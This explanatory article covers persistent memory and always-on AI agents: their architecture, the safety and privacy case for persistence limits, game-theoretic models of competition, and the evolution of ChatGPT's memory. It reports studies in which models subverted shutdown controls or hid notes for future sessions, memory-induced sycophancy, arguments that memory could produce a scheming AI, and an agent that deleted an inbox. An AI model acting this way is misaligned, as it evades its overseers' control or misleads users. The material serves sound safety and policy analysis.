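# Commercial and user pressure toward persistent memory and always-on AI agents

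## What persistent memory and always-on operation are, and why some want them limited

Persistent memory is information about a user or a task that an AI system keeps after a conversation ends and uses in later ones. An always-on agent starts running when triggered by an event or timer, acts without a new prompt, and carries its state from one run to the next. Early chatbots kept nothing from earlier conversations and ran only when a user typed something. Between 2024 and 2026, the main AI companies added both features to their products.

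Some AI safety researchers and privacy advocates want persistence limits, which are rules that restrict what an AI system carries over or how long it may act without renewed instruction. These limits would apply mostly to the software around the model, because the model itself keeps nothing, and this partly determines whether they can survive in a competitive market.

### Memory for a model that keeps nothing

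A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, is stateless, meaning that it takes in text, produces a continuation and retains nothing of the exchange. The amount of text it can take in at once is its context window. A chatbot can follow a conversation because the application sends the earlier messages back to the model along with each new one. When the user opens a new chat, the application leaves those messages out, so the model has no record of them. Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent memory* that all remembering is done by systems built around the model.

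Most of that engineering follows one pattern. Software selects information worth keeping, saves it to a file or database, retrieves it later, and inserts it into the context window before the user's new message. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the simplest version as p = M ∥ q, where M is the list of remembered statements about the user, q is the new question, ∥ means that q follows M, and p is the combined text the model receives. Because the model itself doesn't change, an operator can remove a memory by deleting a line of text, without retraining, which makes limits on memory technically easy.

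Products differ in how they fill M. In the oldest method, the user asks the chatbot to remember something, such as a July trip to Singapore, and the application adds a line to a list of saved notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* acknowledges that ChatGPT wrote such notes only on a strong cue and that they went stale, as the Singapore note would once the trip was over. A second method keeps the old transcripts and searches them. The software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so in Rijo's example a search for "budget pacing" can find a note about "daily spend limits". In the newest method, which ChatGPT now uses, a background process goes through past chats and writes a profile of the user, which the application inserts into new chats. The user doesn't have to ask for anything to be saved, and a passing remark can end up in the profile.

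*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes persistent memory from two things it is easily confused with: long context, the amount of text that fits in a model's window, and long-horizon work, the number of steps a task takes. A model with a very large window may retain nothing tomorrow from today's conversation. Limiting one of the three does not limit the others.

### How an always-on agent runs

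The term "always-on" overstates how much these agents run. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, describes an agent that is asleep most of the time, meaning no model is running and the operator is paying for no computation. The agent has five parts besides the model: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

Suppose a supplier emails a company to say that a contract will renew in March, three months earlier than planned. A small program writes this event to the inbox, usually a database table. If it called the agent directly, two events arriving together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose one of them. A background worker picks up the event and opens a session, which is the transcript of the run's messages and tool calls. It loads a note from memory that the user wants to renegotiate the contract. The model looks up the terms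 and drafts a reply. Here the agent can read email freely but needs approval to send it, so the draft goes to the outbox, where the user will see it. The agent sets a timer for the following week, records what it has done, and stops. When the timer fires, it adds a new event to the inbox and a new session begins. That session has no record of the earlier run except what the agent wrote down.

Commercial products already work much like this. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's example of an agent that noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it after the user approved. Permissions can also cover passwords and keys. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) describes an Anthropic service that runs agents on a schedule and lets them use access keys without seeing them in plain text.

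An agent maintains continuity between runs through its stored records. According to developer documentation from Cloudflare, which hosts such agents, a sleeping agent loses variables held in working memory, open network requests, and timers that exist only inside the running program, but keeps what it wrote to its database. Engineers at Anthropic likewise keep the session, a log that is only added to, separate from the loop that calls the model. The essay *Long-running Agents* distinguishes a process that runs for hours or days from an agent whose identity outlives any single task, but adds that the two blur in practice. The distinction still matters for designing limits, because a rule that stops the process leaves the records intact, and a new process can use them.

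### Four kinds of limit

Persistence limits come in four main kinds, and each already exists somewhere, often for reasons that have nothing to do with AI safety.

- A retention limit deletes stored chats or memories after a set time. Amazon's AgentCore Memory, a service for developers, keeps raw conversation events for 30 days by default, according to Rijo. That timer covers the raw events. The facts and summaries that the service distils from them form a separate, long-term store.
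- Memory off by default leaves the system without persistent memory unless somebody turns it on. Anthropic's memory tool for developers has this character, because the model can only request that a file be read or changed, and the developer's own application has to supply the storage. The temporary or incognito chats in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are weaker, since the user must think to open one.
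- A run limit stops an agent after a set time or at the end of a task unless a person renews it. A tutorial, stevehanov.ca's *Building Autonomous AI Agents*, contains a rudimentary one: a loop that calls the model up to a maximum number of times and then gives up. It counts steps where a stricter rule would count hours.
- Periodic renewal by a person lets an agent continue indefinitely, provided that someone confirms it at intervals. Login tokens that expire have this effect by accident. The company Every ran dozens of agents on rented machines and had to log them in again so often that the chore helped push it to a managed service, according to ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026).

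Every's experience suggests a risk with the last kind. If people see a renewal only as a nuisance, they will pay somebody to get rid of it.

### The safety case

The safety argument for limits begins with the instrumental convergence thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some intermediate aims, including staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". It adds that a robot sent for coffee has a reason to survive only until the coffee arrives, while a system with a broad goal has a use for tools, money, access and continued operation for much longer, whatever the goal is.

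Formal versions represent the horizon with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value, so a reward fifty steps away is worth about 0.5% of an immediate one when γ is 0.9 and about 95% when γ is 0.999. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that optimal policies in a simplified class of decision problems tend to avoid shutdown, because no other state can be reached from it. They conjectured that when γ is close to 1, such policies also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critique, points out that they give no extended argument for this conjecture.

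Other philosophers doubt that much follows from the thesis. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that it needs substantial extra assumptions before it supports any forecast of catastrophe. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a more modest version, in which, by definition, switching an agent off early lowers its chance of reaching a goal that takes time. The paper concedes that this establishes an incentive of unknown size, not a prediction. This version is hard to deny, but it gives a regulator little idea of how much a limit would help.

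There is also a gap between the theory and the products, since remembering a user's diet does not make a chatbot plan further ahead. Running indefinitely does not require long-range planning either. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) specifies an agent that acts forever but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and proposes this short-sightedness as a possible safety feature. People who make the safety case for limiting memory therefore need to explain how it lengthens an agent's effective planning horizon or changes its aims.

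Those who want persistent memory limited give two reasons. The first is that memory can preserve an agent's goals. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey that does not oppose memory, says that storing high-level goals explicitly helps keep agents on course, since they otherwise drift toward whatever looks sensible at the next step. The convergence argument also requires a goal that persists from run to run. The second reason is that memory changes the agent after its developer has finished testing it. The essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that a model with memory will accumulate beliefs and habits that may shift its effective values. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* goes further, arguing that updates to its own long-term memories might turn an initially aligned AI into a consistent schemer,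 one that works covertly against its overseers.

Both accounts rest on argument rather than measurement. The closest experiment is *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. Two of the tasks resemble small-scale limits on persistence. In one, the machine the agent is working on is due to be decommissioned, and the shortcut is to subvert the shutdown controls. In the other, the agent may pass information to the next shift only through an approved queue, and the shortcut is to hide notes for its future sessions.

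Across 1,680 runs, the models took a shortcut in 86, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. Three tasks, including the shutdown task, accounted for 73 of the 86 cases, and four others, including the hidden-notes task, accounted for the remaining 13. Blocking the approved route raised the count from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210, but telling the models that success was critical made no difference. These results are evidence that models sometimes evade such controls when the controls prevent them from finishing a task. They don't show that memory causes the evasion, because the tasks were short and involved no long-running memory, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also didn't test whether the amount an agent remembers affects how far ahead it plans.

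### What memory measurably does to behaviour

Experiments have shown that memory makes many models agree with their users too much, which researchers call sycophancy. *Memadapter* (2026), a paper on reducing sycophancy, scores a response as sycophantic when it distorts factual or moral claims to fit a remembered bias. Adapting tone or format to the user does not count as sycophancy.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user voices a plausible misconception, then put a related test question to five models. Each model saw either the full earlier conversation or only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. The researchers measured how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time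 with the full conversation and 41.2% with notes from Mem0, one of the memory systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% to 40.2%. The increase was much smaller on science questions, where GPT-5.2 went from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

The cause seems to be that the notes keep the user's claim but omit the assistant's rebuttal. Mem0's notes led to about the same amount of sycophancy whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake or argued against it. When the user had explicitly backed down, the sycophancy rate under Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Accurate memories also had a strong effect. When the stored belief was true, the models correctly answered between 72% and 87% of the moral questions they had been getting wrong.

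Those conversations were synthetic, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real ones in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Thirty-eight American students each asked a chatbot about 90 everyday questions over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and counted the answers that found no fault with the poster. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time with no context. Adding a profile distilled from a student's chats raised that by 45 percentage points, while adding the raw chats raised it by 12. For Claude Sonnet 4, the increases were 33 and 2 points. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either, and Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with raw chats but not with profiles. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues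 suspect caused some of the increase.

Experiments with two quite different designs found that, for several models, a condensed profile of the user distorts answers more than the transcript it was drawn from. For those models, a retention limit that deletes old chats but keeps the profile would remove the less distorting of the two.

### Privacy, and the price of forgetting

Privacy is a reason to limit persistent memory whatever one believes about an AI's goals. A company cannot leak, sell or hand to a court data it never kept, and persistent memory puts in one place information that a person used to divide among a doctor, a bank and a few friends. It can also reveal more than the person said. In a study by Jain and colleagues, GPT 4.1 Mini described students' political views from two weeks of ordinary chats, and 71% of the students rated the descriptions as accurate to some degree. *Harness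 the Memory* (2026), a technical comparison of memory designs, lists more persistent surveillance by agents as a possible result of better memory.

A subtler harm occurs when a fact from one part of a user's life affects an answer about another. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 such cases, each pairing a question with a short list of remembered facts, some of them irrelevant. The median model let an irrelevant memory distort its answer in 53% of cases, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. Memories of schooling and upbringing intruded most on medical questions. On 200 further cases that tested sycophancy, the median failure rate was 97%. These figures overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a failure if any of three attempts went wrong. But when they randomly swapped memories between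 cases, intrusions became two to twelve times less frequent, so most of the intrusions depended on the particular memories in each case.

Memory is also useful to users, which counts against limiting it. OpenAI gives the example of a diver who asks which flash trigger to buy. With memory, ChatGPT names a part compatible with the diver's camera and housing, instead of returning a generic checklist and leaving the diver to work out what fits. A retention limit makes users repeat their explanations, and a run limit can cut off work meant to take longer than an afternoon. Cloudflare gives the example of an agent that manages a project for weeks or months and loses anything it has not saved when it stops.

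Losing memory can be dangerous as well as tiresome. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had agents tidy a test inbox for weeks without trouble. Fortune (2026) reported that on the real inbox, the agent lost the original instruction and deleted everything. This is one anecdote, but it shows how a rule that wipes an agent's memory could also erase instructions about what the agent must not do.

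Some of the benefit comes from discarding old information, though. In an internal Anthropic test that Rijo describes, an agent performed 39% better when it had a memory tool and old tool results were automatically cleared from its context window. Clearing alone improved performance by 29%.

Pulipaka and colleagues measured this tradeoff. They passed a memory to the model only if it was similar enough to the question, and raised the similarity threshold in steps. At the strictest setting, intrusions from unrelated parts of the user's life fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a memory that the question called for rose from 20% to 97%. A gentler filter, in which a second model chose the memories, cut intrusions only to 31%, raised missed memories to 27%, and left sycophancy almost unchanged.

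## Why competition may defeat a limit that one company sets alone

Whether a company keeps a limit that its rivals have not adopted depends largely on what it gives up by doing so. Companies' own statements suggest that persistence brings in money in several ways.

### How persistence earns money

Users ask for memory. Soon after GPT-5 launched in 2025, Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman just teased GPT‑6* quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying, "People want models that remember things over time." OpenAI now describes memory as "a critical part of the ChatGPT experience". Companies naturally talk this way about features they are promoting, and neither remark shows how many people would leave ChatGPT if it lacked memory.

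Memory also gives users a reason to stay when a rival's product is better. A user who switches assistants loses, among other things, everything the old one has learned about them. The diver in OpenAI's example would have to describe the camera and housing again, and the new assistant would still lack any preferences the old one had picked up. A user moves only if the rival is better by more than this loss. A retention limit caps the part of the loss that comes from memory. If an assistant deletes each memory after 30 days, a departing user loses at most a month's worth, whereas without the limit the loss can grow for years.

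Kantrowitz (2025), in *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, concluded from an hour-long interview that memory could lock users in to ChatGPT. "Lock-in" is Kantrowitz's interpretation, but Altman does expect people to get to know an AI, invest in it and stay with it. He also said of companies that connect their data to OpenAI's systems, "I expect that'll be pretty sticky too." Rivals want to make it easier for other companies' customers to switch, and Anthropic offers a tool that imports memories from other assistants.

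Subscriptions also bring in income. Altman told Kantrowitz that "the main thing consumers want right now is not more IQ", which leaves features such as memory as a way to compete for subscribers. OpenAI also charges developers for the computation they use. An always-on agent billed this way adds to the bill each time it wakes, so a limit on its runs directly cuts the seller's income. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025, and its revenue and computing capacity have both roughly tripled each year since 2023. Those totals do not show how much memory or agents contributed.

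Advertising is the clearest link between memory and revenue. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its platforms. Someone who chats about hiking may see ads for hiking boots. More than a billion people a month were using Meta AI at the time. Meta does not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target ads. Users of Meta AI cannot opt out of having their other conversations used, according to Reuters' *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025). Meta also benefits from longer conversations, which yield more information for targeting. Roytburg (2025) reported one expert's view that the next step would be designing bots that keep people talking.

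OpenAI followed on 9 February 2026 with a US test of ads for adults on ChatGPT's free tier and its low-cost Go tier. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier responses to ads. The system may also draw on saved memories if the user has switched on both memory and ad personalisation, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. Advertisers do not see the chats or memories. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* reports that Altman had once called ads based on personal details dystopian.

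OpenAI's ad business had an annualised run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $100 million in March 2026, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. The rate had reached $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief put it at $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, but EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that this figure may reflect a holiday peak. OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion in 2026.

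It is unclear how much of the advertising income depends on memory. If a user turns personalisation off, OpenAI still shows ads but chooses them based only on the current chat. Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update memory, carry no ads, so OpenAI earns no advertising money from a user who moves to them for privacy.

### A worked example

Suppose two firms sell competing assistants, and each must decide whether to keep a persistence limit. The figures below are hypothetical quarterly earnings in arbitrary units.

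| | Firm B keeps the limit | Firm B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps the limit | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 30, B earns 65 |
| Firm A drops the limit | A earns 65, B earns 30 | A earns 48, B earns 48 |

If B keeps the limit, A earns 50 by keeping it too and 65 by dropping it. If B drops the limit, A earns 30 by keeping it and 48 by dropping it. A therefore earns more by dropping the limit, whatever B does. B faces the same figures, so both drop the limit and earn 48 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had kept it. This is called a prisoner's dilemma.

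Now add a penalty for dropping the limit. The expected penalty is the chance of detection times the fine, so a fine of 160 with a one-in-ten chance of detection costs a firm 16 on average. The result depends on how this figure compares with the two gains from dropping the limit:

- Below 15, the penalty is smaller than either gain, and both firms still drop the limit.
- Between 15 and 18, each firm does best by copying the other. With a penalty of 16, a firm whose rival keeps the limit earns 50 by keeping it and 49 by dropping it. A firm whose rival has dropped it earns 32 by dropping it and 30 by keeping it. Both outcomes are stable, so what the firms expect of each other decides which one they reach.
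- Above 18, each firm keeps the limit whatever the other does.

A public commitment or a shared standard could change what each firm expects, and in the middle range that could change the outcome without a higher fine. Below 15, expectations don't affect the outcome.

Customers can have the same effect as a penalty. If people who value the limit add more than 18 to A's earnings, A earns more than 48 by keeping the limit even if B doesn't, so A has no reason to drop it. If they add 20, for example, A earns 50, while B, which has no such customers, still earns 65 without the limit. A keeps the limit, but it protects only A's customers.

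The example depends on the assumption that each firm earns slightly more when both keep the limit (50) than when neither does (48). For memory, this may be false. If persistence attracts new users and advertisers, each firm might earn 55 when neither limits it. The firms would then have no reason to want a common rule, and an industry agreement would be unlikely to form or last. A regulator could still enforce the limit, but the expected penalty would have to exceed 25 instead of 18 to ensure that both firms complied.

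Some companies indicate that they will limit themselves only if their competitors do too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the company's October 2026 filing to go public to mean that it will host embedded evaluators but will not pace frontier AI development on its own, and that other measures must apply across the industry. That position concerns the speed of AI development, where the stakes and costs are much larger than for a memory setting.

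### Research on racing and cooperation

In the best-known formal model of the problem, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity and ranges from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

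In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning but raises the chance that its win ends in disaster. For n teams with enmity e, the two effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ is at least as large as en. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If there are only two teams, halving enmity to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to zero.

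Disaster is more likely when teams know their capabilities. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, a team cuts safety only if it is weak, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

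Parts of this apply to consumer assistants. Several companies compete closely and can see each other's features on the day of release. Switching costs work somewhat like enmity, because a company that loses users to a rival with better memory may never win them back, so it has more to lose from coming second.

Other assumptions of the model also fit the market for memory features badly. The model has one race with one winner, whereas companies can copy a memory feature and all go on selling it. It also leaves out customers, who might prefer the safer product. And a disaster in the model leaves every team with nothing, so even the team that causes it has a reason to be careful. When a chatbot's profile of a user leaks or distorts the chatbot's answers, the user bears most of the harm. Ordinary competition over memory is therefore less intense than the race Armstrong and colleagues describe,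 but a company's own reasons for caution are also weaker.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use a model closer to the worked example. The three were then at OpenAI. They argue that competition can push AI companies to invest less in safety than the companies themselves would like, and they give a condition for when a firm will cooperate. Let p be the probability that a firm assigns to its rival keeping the limit. With the figures above, the firm keeps its own limit if

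50p + 30(1 − p) > 65p + 48(1 − p).

No probability satisfies this, so trust alone will not make the firm keep the limit. An expected penalty of 16 lowers the payoff from dropping the limit alone from 65 to 49, and the payoff when both firms drop it from 48 to 32. The firm then keeps the limit if p is above two thirds. With a penalty of 17, p only has to be above one third. The five factors that Askell and colleagues say favour cooperation correspond to the five quantities in this inequality. Cooperation becomes more likely as trust (p) or the reward for mutual restraint (50) rises, as the loss from one-sided restraint (the gap between 30 and 48) shrinks, and as the payoffs from dropping the limit alone (65) or together (48) fall.

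Askell and colleagues point out that one-off games make cooperation look harder than it is, since real companies face the choice many times and can build trust and retaliate. In the worked example, though, retaliation is weak. If B drops its limit one quarter after A does, A gains 15 once and then loses 2 in every later quarter, so A stays ahead for nearly two years. A would stay ahead longer if switching costs kept the users who joined it in the first quarter.

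Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument depends on first movers having at least a moderate advantage, and that latecomers often do better. A latecomer can easily copy an assistant's design, but years of accumulated memories are harder to match unless users can take them along when they leave.

A cooperative arrangement also works poorly when it is unclear what counts as breaking it, and limits on memory are unclear in several ways. A company that deletes old chats on schedule but keeps the profile it built from them could say that it honours a retention limit. Its rivals might disagree and drop their own limits.

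Finally, a race that is bad for companies may be good for everyone else. A price war has the same structure as the worked example, but customers gain from it. If memory helps users more than it harms them, competition that removes limits on memory resembles a price war, and an agreement among companies to withhold memory could look like the collusion that antitrust law exists to prevent. Whether the race is bad overall depends on the harms to users and outsiders, which the companies' earnings leave out.

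### Reasons a limit might survive

One objection to this argument is that a company known for restraint may attract customers who value privacy. Altman told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT will not press users into exclusive relationships with it, and that some competitors will do so. This is a different kind of limit, but it is also one that a company sets alone, and Altman intends to keep it although he expects some competitors not to.

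However, customers reward restraint only if they can judge it. Askell and colleagues expect most buyers to know little about an AI system's risks and so to be less willing to pay for safety. With memory, for example, users notice at once when an assistant has forgotten something they told it, but rarely notice when a stored profile has made it too agreeable.

Business customers are better placed to demand limits. They can put conditions in a contract, and those that handle other people's data have obligations of their own. OpenAI shows no ads on its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans, which removes one use of memory for the customers with the most bargaining power. But it shows none on its Plus and Pro plans for individuals either, so the exemption may depend on how much a customer pays. Business demand can also increase persistence, since the "sticky" corporate relationships Altman hopes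 for require companies to connect their data.

The cost of computation gives sellers a reason to limit agents even without pressure from customers. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* estimates that computing cost OpenAI more than $9 billion in 2025. On a flat monthly subscription, each additional agent run adds costs but no revenue, so capping running time saves the company money. OpenAI already makes a similar trade on its free tier, where people can refuse ads if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. Sellers therefore have a financial reason to keep run limits on flat-price plans, but to loosen them where customers pay by use. They have little financial reason to limit retention, because storing a page of notes is cheap. Limits that exist to save computation will also loosen as computation gets cheaper, whether or not agents have become safer.

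Liability could do more. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, lawsuits and reputation make unsafe products expensive for them. A company that drops a limit can also face legal trouble over its earlier promises. EPIC, an American privacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to suspend Meta's use of AI chats for advertising, citing an existing order that forbids Meta to misrepresent how far it keeps users' information private. EPIC also complained that Meta launched its AI features in September 2023 but disclosed this use of the chats only in October 2025.

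A rule against misrepresentation does little to protect a persistence limit, because a company can comply by announcing the change before making it. Meta began notifying users more than two months ahead, and *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) records that Instagram's privacy policy changed on the planned date. Stricter rules may have more effect. Meta introduced chat-based advertising only in "most regions", and OpenAI at first withheld personalised ads from Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

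### What each view predicts

If competition determines which limits last, a company that sets a limit alone would loosen it soon after a rival offers the same product without it. Memory that starts as an option would become the default at one company after another. The limits that last would be those that bind every major competitor or carry a penalty larger than the gain from dropping them. Voluntary pledges would hold only when each company has good reason to believe the others are complying.

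If the critics are right, we should expect some companies to keep limits even when their rivals do not. Retention limits should last longest in business products and at companies that use privacy as a selling point. Run limits should be tighter on flat-price subscriptions than on pay-per-use plans. Companies should also restore limits after users object or lawsuits begin, even when their rivals have not.

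A company without rivals might still drop a limit because its users want memory, so a dropped limit alone does not show that competition was the cause. The order of events and any reason the company gave at the time help to separate the two explanations. The best evidence against the competitive argument would be a company that kept a limit for years without being legally required to, while losing customers to rivals that did not have the limit.

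## ChatGPT's memory, from saved notes to an automatic profile

OpenAI gave ChatGPT persistent memory in 2024. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatGPT as the first conversational AI to have the feature, so OpenAI was not catching up with a rival. Memory was also on by default from the start, so there was no stricter default for competition to loosen. Over the next two years, OpenAI changed how much ChatGPT kept, how it chose what to keep, and how easily a user could inspect or erase it.

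### Four versions

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test of memory on 13 February 2024 with a small share of free and paying users. OpenAI updated that page as it released later versions, and its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) cover the most recent version. The news site TechYes reported the default for 2024, and Neowin's *ChatGPT memory upgrade extends to Free users* (2025) reports the 2025 default for free users.

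| Version | What ChatGPT stored | Who chose it | Default | How to turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories (test February 2024, launch April 2024) | A list of short notes | The user, by asking, or ChatGPT | On | One switch in the settings; users could also delete single notes |
| Chat history (April 2025, paid plans) | The notes, plus information from all past chats | ChatGPT chose the added information | On, except for people who had already turned memory off | Separate switches for notes and chat history |
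| Lighter version (June 2025, free plan) | The notes, plus information from recent chats | ChatGPT chose the added information | On, except in Europe, where users had to turn it on | The same two switches |
| Dreaming (June 2026, starting with paid US accounts) | A written profile that ChatGPT keeps up to date | ChatGPT, though the user can correct it | On, with the option of going back to saved notes | A memory switch; from 12 June, a command that also deletes the profile |

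Even the first version of ChatGPT's memory could save details without being asked. In one of OpenAI's examples, a parent mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish, and when she later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked. Deleting a chat did not delete the notes saved from it. After the test, in response to feedback, OpenAI began showing a notice whenever ChatGPT changed its notes. By September 2024, free users had memory too.

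The April 2025 version added memory drawn from past chats. OpenAI told users that these details could change as ChatGPT updated what was helpful to remember, whereas saved notes stayed until the user deleted them. A year later, OpenAI revealed that this feature was the first version of "dreaming", its name for building memories from old chats in the background.

Free users got less because rereading their old chats takes more computation than storing notes, which makes it more expensive. The lighter version gave them only "short term continuity", and they did not get dreaming until 2026, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. By then OpenAI had cut the computation needed to serve dreaming to free users by a factor of about five, which it says made the free version practical.

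None of the four versions had a retention limit. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, there is no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can draw from chat history. The deletion periods the page mentions begin only when the user acts. For example, if someone turns off the use of chat history, OpenAI schedules the information drawn from it for deletion within 30 days but keeps the chats.

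### From a list to a profile

ChatGPT wrote saved notes during conversations and didn't revise them afterward, whereas Dreaming draws on many conversations and revises what it wrote before. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with sections such as work, hobbies and travel.

OpenAI illustrates the difference with the example of a user who has returned to California from Singapore and wants takeaway food. With a stale memory, ChatGPT works out that it is 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends places there that are open all night. With dreaming, ChatGPT updates the profile after the trip to say that the user went to Singapore in July 2026, and it looks for restaurants near the user's home.

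A profile that ChatGPT keeps rewriting is harder for the user to control. The user can read a summary of it, type a correction or highlight a passage to change, but the summary may omit details that ChatGPT still uses. Under some replies, ChatGPT lists the chats, files or emails it drew on, but this list may also be incomplete. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete the original.

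To erase a fact completely, the user has to remove it from the summary and the saved notes, delete the chat where it first came up, and deal with any files or connected apps, such as Gmail, that also contain it. Deleting the whole profile and turning memory off leaves the old chats in place, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory on again.

OpenAI has since added some settings that limit memory and others that extend it. From August 2026, users could change an existing project to "project-only" memory, which keeps information from passing between that project and their other chats. The same month, OpenAI let users choose to have a temporary chat draw on their existing memories. Temporary chats still don't do this by default, and they create no new memories unless the user saves the chat. Computer History, which records a user's activity in other apps, is off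 by default.

### How OpenAI tested Dreaming

OpenAI compared its 2024, 2025 and 2026 systems on three abilities.

The first was carrying context forward. ChatGPT gets a question that depends on a fact from an earlier chat, like the underwater photographer's question about flash equipment, and earns credit if its answer uses the fact correctly. Scores rose from 41.5% for the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026, according to The Decoder.

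The second was following preferences. A vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones without repeating the requirement. This score rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. The third was staying current, which the test measures with questions whose right answers change over time. That score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. The newest system still fails about one recall question in six and one time-dependent question in four.

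These are large improvements on the problem OpenAI set out to solve, that ChatGPT forgot things or remembered them wrongly. The tests are much less informative about memories that affect an answer when they shouldn't. The preference test covers instructions such as not bringing up a certain person again, but none of the three measures whether a profile makes ChatGPT too agreeable, or how often a fact from one part of a user's life distorts advice about another. Pulipaka and colleagues measured a tradeoff between recall and such intrusions, so a system that OpenAI tuned for recall could have become more prone to them without these tests detecting it.

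### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

Dash and colleagues examined the saved notes directly. They recruited ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The users requested their chat histories from OpenAI, using their right under European data protection law to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and donated the histories to the researchers. To find the notes, the researchers searched for the message that appears in the records when ChatGPT updates its memory, then traced each update back to what the user had just written. They found 2,050 memory entries from 1,058 conversations. Fifteen of the 80 people had no entries.

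Only 84 entries in this sample, or 4%, followed an explicit request, and ChatGPT created the rest without one. This somewhat complicates OpenAI's 2026 account, which says that saved memories relied on strong cues. Dreaming changed when ChatGPT selected what to save and what happened to it afterward, but ChatGPT was already selecting most of these notes before Dreaming arrived.

The 96% figure depends on a keyword search for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that". The search would miss requests phrased in other words and could count unrelated uses of "save" as requests. Neither error seems likely to overturn such a lopsided result.

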